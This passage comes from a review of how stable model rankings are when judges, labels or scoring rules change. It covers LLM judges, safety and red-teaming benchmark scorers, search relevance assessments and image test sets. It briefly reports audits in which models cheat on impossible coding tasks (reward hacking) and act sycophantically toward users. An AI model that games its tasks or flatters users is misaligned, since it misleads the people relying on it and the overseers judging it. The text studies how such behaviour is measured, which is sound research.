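| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
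| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

For the last judge, the scores on the five criteria explain almost none of its overall preferences. Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate, though. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the type of question. A judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics and style more weight in poetry would be following its instructions, but a formula with one set of weights would count part of this as error. These judges are also old and fairly weak by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

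Feuer and colleagues found a second problem that could make a ranking look more stable than it should. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between scores was above 0.93. If a judge gives the answers it prefers high scores on every criterion, changing the weights will hardly change the order, because every criterion carries nearly the same information. Stability under new weights is more convincing when scores can differ across criteria, as they do in BankerToolBench.

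After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Bradley–Terry scores, the five criteria explained 99.8 per cent of the variation. They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty in the judgments, but ordinary averaging could produce nearly the same result. Suppose that differences between models account for 5 per cent of the variation in single verdicts, and that random departures from the rubric account for 26 per cent, as for GPT-4o mini. Averaging over 500 questions shrinks the departures to 26/500, or about 0.05 per cent, and the criteria then explain 5/5.05, or 99 per cent, of what remains. The departures may therefore do little harm to the ranking, unless they favour particular models, which the 99.8 per cent figure can't rule out.

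The team also had judges score some criteria in separate runs instead of all together. The scores changed considerably, but the order of the models stayed the same.

### Forcing a choice

The range of verdicts a judge can give matters too. On Arena-Hard Auto, judges can call an answer better or much better, and the benchmark counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one. A model that is slightly better on 60 questions and much worse on 40 would win 60 to 40 if every preference counted equally, but it loses 120 to 60 under this weighting.

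Problems also arise when more than one answer is correct. Suppose a rubric requires raters to label comments as toxic or not toxic, and someone comments "Nice work, genius" under a news story. The comment is toxic if it is sarcastic and harmless if it is sincere, so a careful rater may find both labels reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between raters, because a single rater can accept both labels.

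If raters have to choose one answer, we can't tell which of them would also have accepted another. Suppose 35 per cent of raters label a comment "toxic". They might see only the toxic reading, while everyone else sees only the harmless one. Or 20 per cent might see only the toxic reading and 30 per cent might accept both, with half of that 30 per cent choosing "toxic". In the second case, half of all raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, which could matter to a website deciding whether to remove the comment.

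Forced choice can also lead developers to pick the wrong judge. In a set of 100 comments, for example, 60 might be plainly harmless, 10 plainly toxic and 30 open to either reading. Human raters see both readings of the 30 but answer "not toxic" when they have to choose. Judge A also sees both readings but answers "toxic". Judge B misses the toxic reading and answers "not toxic".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
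|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people when everyone must choose one answer | 70% | 100% |
| Agreement with people when everyone may give all reasonable answers | 100% | 70% |

A developer who used forced choice would pick judge B. If a website wanted to remove everything that could reasonably be read as toxic, judge B would miss 30 of the 40 comments.

Guerdan and colleagues found a similar switch among eight judge models on a real set of online comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with people's forced choices. Mistral Small came seventh, but it was the best judge once the test allowed for several acceptable answers. Claude's decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. In the final version of the study, which covers nine judges and 11 rating tasks, the researchers report that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31 per cent worse.

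The human side of this comparison is partly hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The team had to assume how often a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, so they tried a range of rates based on the judge models, which had answered in both forms. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, the judges' own rates ran from 0.1 to 0.53. The best forced-choice measure there compares the full spread of answers instead of only the most common one. It selected judges that were nearly as good until the assumed human rate reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often people really find both answers acceptable.

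The same ambiguity can reverse a ranking of the models that the judges score. Suppose 5 per cent of one model's outputs are plainly toxic and 30 per cent are ambiguous, while 15 per cent of another's are plainly toxic and 5 per cent are ambiguous. The first model is safer if only plainly toxic outputs count (5 per cent against 15), but the second is safer if ambiguous outputs count too (20 per cent against 35). A judge that has to answer yes or no must count each ambiguous output one way or the other, even if nobody has decided which way is right.

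The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Developers who already have forced-choice ratings can have a small sample of items rated both with and without the "maybe" option, then use it to estimate how raters would have used that option on the rest. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, 100 items rated both ways were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

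## How stable are safety rankings across scoring methods?

Safety benchmarks also need a rule for scoring ambiguous responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news. It answers with an obvious joke, a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and adds that the story isn't true. Software that searches for refusal phrases finds none and marks the response harmful. A person might mark it harmless because nobody would believe it. The verdict depends on what counts as harm, so no answer key can settle it.

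Researchers often don't define harm themselves. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever the scoring model classified as harmful.

### From any answer to usable detail

The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared set very different thresholds, as their scorers' unsafe rates for the same ForbiddenQuestions responses show.

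| Scorer | What it looks for | Approximate unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | No refusal, with specific and convincing content | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance with a request that breaks policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

A scorer's written criteria don't reliably predict how strict it will be. StrongREJECT has more demanding criteria than HarmEval, yet it gave the higher rate here. On the benchmarks' own prompts, StrongREJECT gave the lower average, 0.21 compared with 0.57 for HarmEval.

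### Five prompt sets crossed with five scorers

Two safety benchmarks can give different results because they use different prompts or score the answers differently. To separate these causes, Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired every prompt set with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models (altered to stop them refusing), and six popular fine-tuned models, some specialised in medicine or finance.

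Khan and Hadfield-Menell then measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed only the scorer or only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. But scorers mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and the p-value was 0.05, so they call the comparison suggestive. Each scorer also combines a judge model, rubric, scale, threshold and examples, and the experiment doesn't show which of these matters most.

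Disagreement between scorers depended on how each benchmark's builders chose the prompts. It was smallest for StrongREJECT's prompts (a standard deviation of 0.107), which its builders picked for having specific, checkable answers, and largest for HarmEval's (0.197), which its builders filtered for toxic wording. A toxic question can have a mild answer, and scorers disagree about such answers.

A harsher scorer can raise every model's rate, so none of this shows that the ranking changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer and ranked the models under each of the 20 remaining combinations. The safest model, Gemma 2, always placed among the three safest, and two abliterated models always placed among the four least safe.

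The models in the middle moved much more. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, ranged over nine positions, and Meditron3 and Llama-Finance-8B each ranged over six. The standard deviation of WiroAI-Finance's rank was about 2.6, compared with 3.7 for a rank drawn at random from 1 to 13, so knowing its rank under one combination doesn't help much in predicting its rank under another.

The stability at the unsafe end of the ranking is partly expected, because almost any scorer will detect that a model has stopped refusing. The 20 combinations vary both prompts and scorers, so the nine-position range isn't due to scorers alone. Some of the movement in rank is probably also chance, since each model answered each prompt only once and models in the middle can have very similar rates.

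### Do benchmarks agree about the same harm?

Since all five benchmarks base their harm categories on usage policies, two benchmarks with a "privacy" category ought to rank models similarly on privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked this with a test that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske published in 1959. For each category they calculated two average rank correlations:

- **Same harm, different benchmarks:** how similarly two benchmarks rank the models on, say, fraud.
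- **Different harms, same benchmark:** how similarly one benchmark ranks the models on fraud and on each of its other categories.

A category passes if the correlation between model rankings for the same harm on different benchmarks is higher than the correlation for different harms on the same benchmark. If it is lower, a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the harm.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Passes? |
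|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | Yes |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | Yes |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | Yes |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | No |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | No |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | No |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | No |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | No |
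| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | No |

Whether a category passes or fails means little for the first seven, where the two correlations differ by less than 0.03 and there are only 13 models. The test is also hard to pass, because a model that refuses often will look safe on both fraud and malware, which raises the correlation between different harms. A category can therefore fail even when benchmarks agree well about it, as malware does.

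Noise alone, perhaps from having few prompts, does not seem to explain the low correlations between benchmarks in the last three categories. It would also lower the correlations within each benchmark, but a model's rank on privacy still correlated at 0.685 with its rank on other harms in the same benchmark. Each benchmark therefore seems to measure something fairly consistently under the heading of privacy, but what it measures differs between benchmarks.

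The prompts that scorers disagreed on most suggest that they differ in how much explanation they allow. Some of these prompts ask how surveillance cameras or data breaches can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only step-by-step instructions. Other prompts lead models to refuse but explain the topic anyway, which HarmEval's broad rubric may flag and other scorers treat as safe. However, Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name only, so some of the disagreement may arise because the benchmarks include different questions under the same label.

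### Two scorers that disagree about the safer model

A change of scorer can reverse the order of two models even when the responses are identical. Wan and colleagues collected responses to 520 harmful requests from each of two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and marked them with eight scorers that are common in the literature:

- a list of refusal phrases, which counts any response without one as harmful;
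- three classifiers, which are models trained to detect harmful text: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation;
- GPT-4o with four different judge prompts, some of which state criteria for harm and some of which don't.

The first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, using written guidelines. The models were about equally safe by these labels, and six of the eight scorers put them within one percentage point of each other. The other two scorers ranked the models in opposite orders.

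| Scorer | Llama 2 responses rated harmful | Llama 3 responses rated harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer because it did not flag 16 of the 26 responses that the annotator had labelled harmful. Fourteen of those 16 were misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The gap is partly due to different thresholds for harm. The classifier requires an unambiguous example of what was requested, while the annotator counted fake news as harmful if it could plausibly cause harm.

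OpenAI Moderation rated Llama 3 less safe than Llama 2 mostly because of false positives. It evaluates the response without the request, and it flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless. Thirty-two of these contained a refusal phrase, and most were replies to requests about bombs or weapons. The annotator agreed with only seven of its flags for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3, so without the false positives the two models would have had nearly the same number of flagged responses.

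This reversal is therefore weaker evidence of fragility than it first seems. A scorer that flags refusals isn't a reasonable measure of harm, even if researchers use it. The gap under the HarmBench classifier was no longer statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Few responses were harmful, so the whole gap came from 13 verdicts. The human labels are a reference point rather than ground truth, because they come from one person.

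A much larger difference did hold across scorers. One of the two methods that Wan and colleagues used to provoke the models worked better than the other by at least 58 percentage points under all eight.

Even with a fixed scorer, the measured rate of harmful responses can depend on the threshold. With one judge prompt, GPT-4o gave scores from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3 per cent. The threshold hardly affected the results from a judge with a scale from 0 to 10, where rates ranged from 5.6 to 6.2 per cent, because nearly all the scores were near the ends of the scale.

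### Rankings that hold when only the judge changes

Several safety benchmarks have changed only the judge while keeping the same definition of harm, and their rankings mostly stayed the same. *UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that handle both text and images, got the same ranking from each of three judge models, from the three combined, and from human annotators.

*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of risks specific to Korean culture, used two judges to score 12 models. On one of its two prompt sets, one judge flagged 21.4 per cent of responses as unsafe and the other flagged 23.3 per cent. Both flagged 13.8 per cent and at least one flagged 30.9 per cent, so they agreed on fewer than half of the responses that either considered unsafe. The most and least vulnerable models were still the same whether a response counted as unsafe when a single judge was used and flagged it, when either of the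 two did, or only when both did. Removing the judge from a model's own family moved that model by at most two places in the ranking.

Where the order changes, the models' scores are usually close. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how models respond to physical risks, compared its GPT-5 judge with a Claude judge and a Gemini judge on five models. The Claude judge kept the order on both parts of the benchmark. The Gemini judge kept it on one part, but on the other it moved the benchmark developers' own model from second place to fourth, behind two models that had scored up to 1.9 points lower with GPT-5.

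Rankings can also change when judges mark their own company's models. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four judge models mark 50 answers from each of four models, and the order changed when only judges from other companies marked each model. On average, a judge from the same company raised a model's odds of a good verdict enough to turn a score of 80 per cent into about 85. But with 50 answers per model, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of nearly six points, so models with close scores would be hard to rank even without this effect.

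These results agree with Zhang's, whose 12 judge prompts shared one definition of harm and seldom reordered models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also changed the definition, and their rankings changed much more. No experiment has varied the judge and the definition separately on the same models, but the pattern suggests that a safety ranking depends more on how harm is defined than on which model acts as judge.

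### Is safety a single scale?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tests how far a single safety score for a model can be trusted. It covers six models and four benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to produce one answer. This gave 60,112 scored responses.

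Gringras used generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores into its sources, to estimate how well differences between the models' average scores would carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds. The resulting coefficient, G, was 0.251 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The largest source of variation, at about 59 per cent, was the interaction between model and benchmark, meaning that different benchmarks favoured different models. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G only to 0.51.

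The 95 per cent interval for G is wide, from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good), because only five models had complete data. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as finding near-zero generalizability, but the October 2026 version gives a G of 0.00 only for the data before exclusions, which included 2,000 answers from the wrong Gemini model. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark gives a G of 0.58. These figures are a good reason not to rely on a combined score, but they don't show that one would be worthless.

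A low G also isn't surprising when the benchmarks measure such different things. A model can be truthful and still refuse too much. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used much more data, from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, and found that three separate factors explain most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harms that depend on context. If that's right, two combined safety scores can rank the same models differently just because they weight these factors differently.

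### Sycophancy and honesty

Few studies have tested whether rankings on sycophancy or honesty stay the same when the scoring method changes. The clearest test for sycophancy is also by Gringras, who gave five models the same 70 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Software checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, and a judge model graded the open-ended ones. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. The last column gives results from the main study, which used about 500 multiple-choice questions.

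| Model | 70 questions, multiple choice | 70 questions, open | About 500 questions, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 11.0% |

On the 70 questions, GPT-5.2 leads in the multiple-choice version and Opus leads in the open version. DeepSeek and Mistral also trade places, so two of the ten model pairs reverse. Gringras attributes the reordering to the format. But Opus also leads on the larger multiple-choice test, so the choice of questions may explain part of the change at the top. Changing the format clearly affects the scores, since Opus gained 33 points and GPT-5.2 only three, but 70 questions are too few to say how it affects the ranking.

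Scaffolds can also change the order, although they change the model's behaviour as well as its score. Two of the three scaffolds kept the five models in the same order on sycophancy. The third, which splits a question into parts and answers them separately, moved Opus from first place to third.

Changing the definition of sycophancy may matter more than changing the format. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) lists benchmarks that measure whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how many objections it takes, or whether the model protects the user's self-image too much. *PARROT* (2025) reports that four tests in one benchmark, Syco-bench, correlated at less than 0.3 with each other. The tests covered taking the user's side, mirroring their views, favouring ideas attributed to them, and accepting delusions. With correlations that low, a model could easily do well on one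 test and badly on another.

Judges of sycophancy may also favour some models. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, Gemini 3 Flash's scores were closer to human scores when it marked GPT-5 Mini's answers than when it marked its own. The comparison covered only two models, so it points to a possible problem with rankings rather than establishing one.

There is even less evidence about honesty. The nearest comes from Gringras, who used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Telling six models to check hard for misconceptions raised the weakest model's score from 69.0 to 87.7 per cent and the strongest's from 98.3 to 98.7. The gap between them shrank by more than half, but only one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. This experiment changed the instructions rather than the scoring method. TruthfulQA also measures whether answers are true, which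 is different from whether a model says what it believes.

### Automated alignment audits

In an automated audit, the test can change from one run to the next. In Petri, a widely used tool, an auditor model generates a situation that might lead the target model to misbehave, and a judge model then scores the conversation. Developers use such tools to compare models. Anthropic, for example, published results from a related tool, Bloom, for 16 models on four behaviours, including sycophancy towards delusions.

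Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much Petri's scores depend on the auditor and on the background material it receives. They used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, to audit two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, usually 20 times in each setting. Three judge models scored each audit from 1 to 10 and agreed moderately with each other.

The scores varied widely with the material given to the auditor. When Grok audited itself for reward hacking, which here meant cheating on impossible coding tasks, its average score was 1.3 with a real codebase to draw on and 9.1 with records of its behaviour on a related benchmark. Much of the increase appeared when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract, so the description of the cheating seems to have helped more than the records did.

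The order of the two targets was more stable than their scores. DeepSeek was more sycophantic in five of the six combinations of auditor and background material. In the sixth, where GPT-5.6 had the codebase, Grok scored 5.0 and DeepSeek 4.1, but the confidence intervals overlap. On reward hacking, Grok scored higher in five of the six combinations, and both models scored below 2 in the exception. However, this is only one pair of models, and they differed clearly on sycophancy in most settings. Changing the auditor could easily reorder the models in an audit of many similar ones.

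## Why do many rankings survive heavy disagreement over labels?

Search-engine researchers have studied this question for decades. To test a search system, they give it a set of queries and have people, called assessors, decide which of the returned documents are relevant. Assessors often disagree, and this is the most common criticism of these tests. Yet the ranking of the systems usually barely changes when different assessors judge the documents.

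### Search engines under different assessors

The best-known experiment is in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, by Ellen Voorhees of NIST, the US standards institute, which runs a search evaluation called TREC. The experiment used three independent sets of judgments for 48 TREC queries. The first set came from the people who wrote the queries and the other two from other TREC assessors, 14 people in all (NIST, *Experiment 1*).

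Overlap between two assessors is the number of documents both call relevant, divided by the number at least one of them does. The first assessor's overlap with the other two was 0.42 and 0.49. These figures overstate agreement, because Voorhees had the later assessors judge most of the documents that the first called relevant but only a sample of the rest. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates 0.30 and 0.35 for the full set. So when one assessor considered a document relevant, there was a good chance that another didn't.

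Voorhees then scored the search systems many times, using one assessor's judgments for some queries and another's for the rest. The scores changed with the assessor, but Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.938, according to NIST's *Consistency*. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, so two sets of judgments ordered only about 16 pairs differently on average. In a second experiment, the alternative judgments came from a university team that had entered the evaluation, and tau was still 0.896.

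NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* gives two reasons. A system's score is an average over many queries, and rankings based on different labels were highly correlated even with only 25 queries. Most queries also have a core of clearly relevant documents, which assessors agree on and search systems tend to put first. Much of the disagreement is therefore about marginal documents further down the list, which affect the score less.

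A less reassuring explanation is that almost any labels reward systems for returning what other systems return. In 2001, Soboroff and colleagues labelled randomly chosen documents as relevant, and the resulting ranking of systems still correlated moderately with the official one. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) explains that picking at random implicitly favoured documents that many systems had found. In one TREC evaluation, an average of 11 systems returned each relevant document, compared with three for each irrelevant one. Two rankings can therefore agree partly because both reward conventional systems, and both might undervalue a system that finds good documents the others miss.

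### The same test on modern systems

Assessors have more room to disagree in newer search tests, because the queries come without a description of what the user wanted. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on 43 such queries from TREC 2019. Eight academics judged the documents again on a four-grade scale, with two academics assigned to each query.

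Two annotators interpreted the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" differently. One imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone who already knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between them, and so rejected nearly every document. Across all the queries, the new judgments had an overlap of just 0.15 with the original grades, or about 0.46 when Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant and not relevant. Tau between the original ranking and the rankings from the new judgments was still 0.88.

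Traditional keyword systems mostly kept their ranks, while systems that use or learned from large language models moved the most. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same test have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions.

The study also scored the new annotators as if they were search systems, by ranking documents according to their grades. The best of these rankings scored 0.81 out of 1 against the original judgments, and the leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might just be better at predicting the original assessors' judgments, without being more useful to anyone else.

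### Can a language model replace the assessors?

Judge models have renewed the debate over whether rankings survive a change of labels. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge documents from TREC 2021. The top system stayed first and tau with the official ranking was 0.86, but the researchers still warned against dropping human assessors. After TREC 2024, however, Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that their judge, UMBRELA, could replace fully manual judgments. Its ranking of 75 systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human one, close to the minimum of 0.9 that *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests, based on Voorhees's second experiment.

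Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, examined the top of the same ranking, where tau was only 0.51 among the 20 systems that human assessors rated best. The system ranked first under UMBRELA's labels came fifth under the human labels, and the system ranked first under the human labels came sixth under UMBRELA's.

This is good evidence that UMBRELA can't be relied on to pick the best system, but weaker evidence that people could. Human assessors had judged only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz don't give a tau for two groups of people ranking the same 20 systems. People can also disagree about the top systems. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian test of 15 search systems, one human annotator's labels moved the third-placed system to ninth, perhaps partly because that annotator had judged fewer documents. Rankings from the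 judge models in that test had taus of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking on one common measure.

Clarke and Dietz's other objection is harder to answer. A search system, like a judge, decides whether documents are relevant, so developers can build the judge into the system. One team did this deliberately at TREC 2024, using GPT-4o's relevance judgments to order its results. Its entry ranked fifth when UMBRELA labeled the documents and 28th when people did.

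Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The reordering improved the systems even when people judged the results, so honest developers would have a reason to do it. But tau between the automatic and human rankings fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where seven of the ten possible pairs of systems were in opposite orders. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels.

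### How a high tau can hide reversals at the top

The taus of 0.89 and 0.51 describe the same two rankings. The full set of 75 systems has 2,775 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that about 153 of them are reversed. The top 20 systems have 190 pairs, and a tau of 0.51 means that about 47 are reversed. So pairs within the top 20 are 7 per cent of all pairs but roughly 30 per cent of the reversals.

Most of the other pairs are easy, because they compare a good system with a much worse one. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge can't distinguish the leading ones. In an extreme case, a judge might put 40 weak systems in the right order below ten strong ones, but order the strong ones at random. About 22 or 23 of the 1,225 pairs would be reversed, and tau would still be 0.96, which is higher than Voorhees's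 average.

Reporting tau separately for the top-ranked models helps, but a low value for them is hard to interpret without a baseline. These models usually have similar scores, so even a second sample of queries judged by the same people would reorder some of them.

### New tests for image classifiers

Image classification provides some of the most striking examples of stable rankings. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, the field's main benchmark. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, with new photographs from the same website and new labels from crowdworkers. Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. A straight line described the results well:

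new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

If new scores rise in a straight line with old ones, the models stay in the same order, and because the slope is above 1, the gaps between them grew slightly. Models with close scores could still swap places. The model that was first on the original test, with 82.9 per cent, came third on the new one, and the model that was fourth, with 82.5 per cent, came first. Both scored 72.2 per cent on the new images, so the data can't reliably separate them.

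In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) collected images for 1,000 categories unrelated to ImageNet's and labelled them automatically from web captions. They then trained nine well-known model architectures from scratch on this noisy data, with the same tuning budget for each. The nine ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

Those nine models span more than a decade of progress, with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 85 per cent. Neighbouring models differ by 3.5 points on average, much more than usually separates the top models on a current leaderboard. The result is strong evidence that large improvements carry over to other data and labels, but it provides little evidence about small ones.

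*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) relabelled ImageNet itself and found a strong linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new labels for the weaker half of its models. The better models were again the problem, because the relationship was weaker among them. Some models' predictions matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. For such models, a higher score on the original labels may partly reflect learning those labels' mistakes, much as Parry and colleagues feared for search.

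Language models haven't shown the same stability across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found contradictory rankings even between benchmarks meant to measure similar skills. They then gave every model the same training on each benchmark before testing the models on it. According to a summary by Papernotes, this raised the average tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of reversed pairs fell from 24 to 12 per cent.

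A likely reason for the difference is that the image classifiers were all trained on the same data, while each language-model developer chooses its own, so some models will have been trained more on a given kind of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for two mathematics benchmarks, using a method that doesn't need training examples. These experiments changed the questions as well as the labels, so they don't show how fragile rankings are to labels alone. Someone who plans to use a model as released will care about the ranking before the extra training.

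### Three conditions for a stable order

These results, and many of those in earlier sections, fit a simple account. A ranking tends to survive new labels if:

- the disagreement over labels has little to do with which model produced the output;
- the score averages over many items;
- the models are far apart to begin with.

A small calculation shows what happens when each condition fails. Suppose model A passes 70 per cent of the items and model B passes 60 per cent. A new annotator reverses each verdict with probability d, independently of the others. The expected gap shrinks from g to (1 − 2d)g, and the new gap varies around that value with a standard deviation of

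√(2d(1 − d) / n)

where n is the number of items. With d = 0.2 and 1,000 items, the ten-point lead shrinks to six points, and the standard deviation is 1.8 points. B then has about one chance in 2,500 of overtaking A, even though the new annotator has reversed a fifth of all the verdicts.

| Case | Verdicts reversed | Items | Original lead (points) | Expected new lead (points) | Chance that the order reverses |
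|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 20% | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.04% |
| Few items | 20% | 50 | 10 | 6 | 23% |
| Close models | 20% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 37% |
| Disagreement falls on one model | 9% | 1,000 | 10 | −7.5 | Almost 100% |

In the last row, the new annotator dislikes something about A's style and rejects a quarter of A's outputs that had passed, but agrees with every verdict on B. A falls to 52.5 per cent and B stays at 60. This annotator reverses fewer than half as many verdicts as the one in the first row, yet the order is almost certain to change, and adding more items would make the reversal more certain. You therefore can't tell from a single figure for agreement between annotators whether a ranking would survive a change of annotator.

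Real disagreement over labels is rarely independent of the systems being ranked. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found that assessors' disagreement about a document depends strongly on how highly the search systems rank it. System rankings were less stable when simulated assessors followed this pattern than when they changed judgments at random.

The stability of a ranking also depends on the kind of error assessors make. The same paper describes a 2010 simulation by Carterette and Soboroff in which strict assessors left the ranking of systems stable and lenient ones disrupted it, probably because most documents are irrelevant. If 8 documents in 100 are relevant and an assessor wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, the set of relevant documents loses fewer than one. If the assessor wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the other 92, the set gains between four and five irrelevant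 documents, more than half the number of relevant ones.

Rankings can be stable when verdicts on individual items aren't, because each system's score is averaged over items. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that in Upadhyay and colleagues' study, the rankings from human and automatic labels agreed less when systems were compared on one query at a time. *JuStRank* also distinguished between judge models' verdicts on individual items and the system rankings they produce.

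Of the three conditions, leaderboards most often lack distance between models. Jha calculated that a new annotator pool would move some models on a large leaderboard but leave most pairs in order. Whether that counts as stable depends on whether the reader cares about the whole list or the order of two neighbouring models.

### A test of severity that found no reversals

A judge's severity cancels out when the same judge marks every model. It does not cancel out when researchers rank judges by how closely their scores match human scores, because a harsh judge will score most items too low. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 essay-marking study from the first section, tested whether severity changes rankings of judges.

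In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 judge models marked 977 Brazilian student essays, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below. The study ranked the judges by quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

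The preregistered test estimated each judge's severity on one half of the essays and subtracted it from that judge's scores on the other half. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges then changed order. The largest reversal was only 0.029 on the kappa scale, but a reversal had to exceed 0.107 to be distinguishable from what randomly shuffled corrections would produce across so many pairs. The study therefore reported no reversal attributable to severity.

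A threshold of about 0.11 is very high for this ranking, because the best and worst judges were only about 0.20 apart over all the essays. The top five scored between 0.336 and 0.367, so severity could have put them in any order without the test detecting it. The test could rule out large effects, but smaller ones could still change the ranking.

The choice of agreement measure changed the order of the judges. Llama 3.3 70B, the only judge more lenient than the human markers, tied for first on kappa over all the essays but tied for ninth on ordinary correlation, which ignores severity. Claude Opus 4.6, which marked 147 points below the human scores on average, had the highest correlation but came fifth on kappa. Severity may explain part of this difference, but kappa also depends on how widely a judge spreads its scores.

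## How few votes or labels must change to put another model first?

Suppose model A scores 400 out of 500 and model B scores 395, but on some questions the answer key lists A's wrong answer instead of B's right one. Correcting one of these labels takes a point from A and gives one to B, so the gap shrinks by two. Three such corrections, which change 0.6 per cent of the labels, put B ahead by one point.

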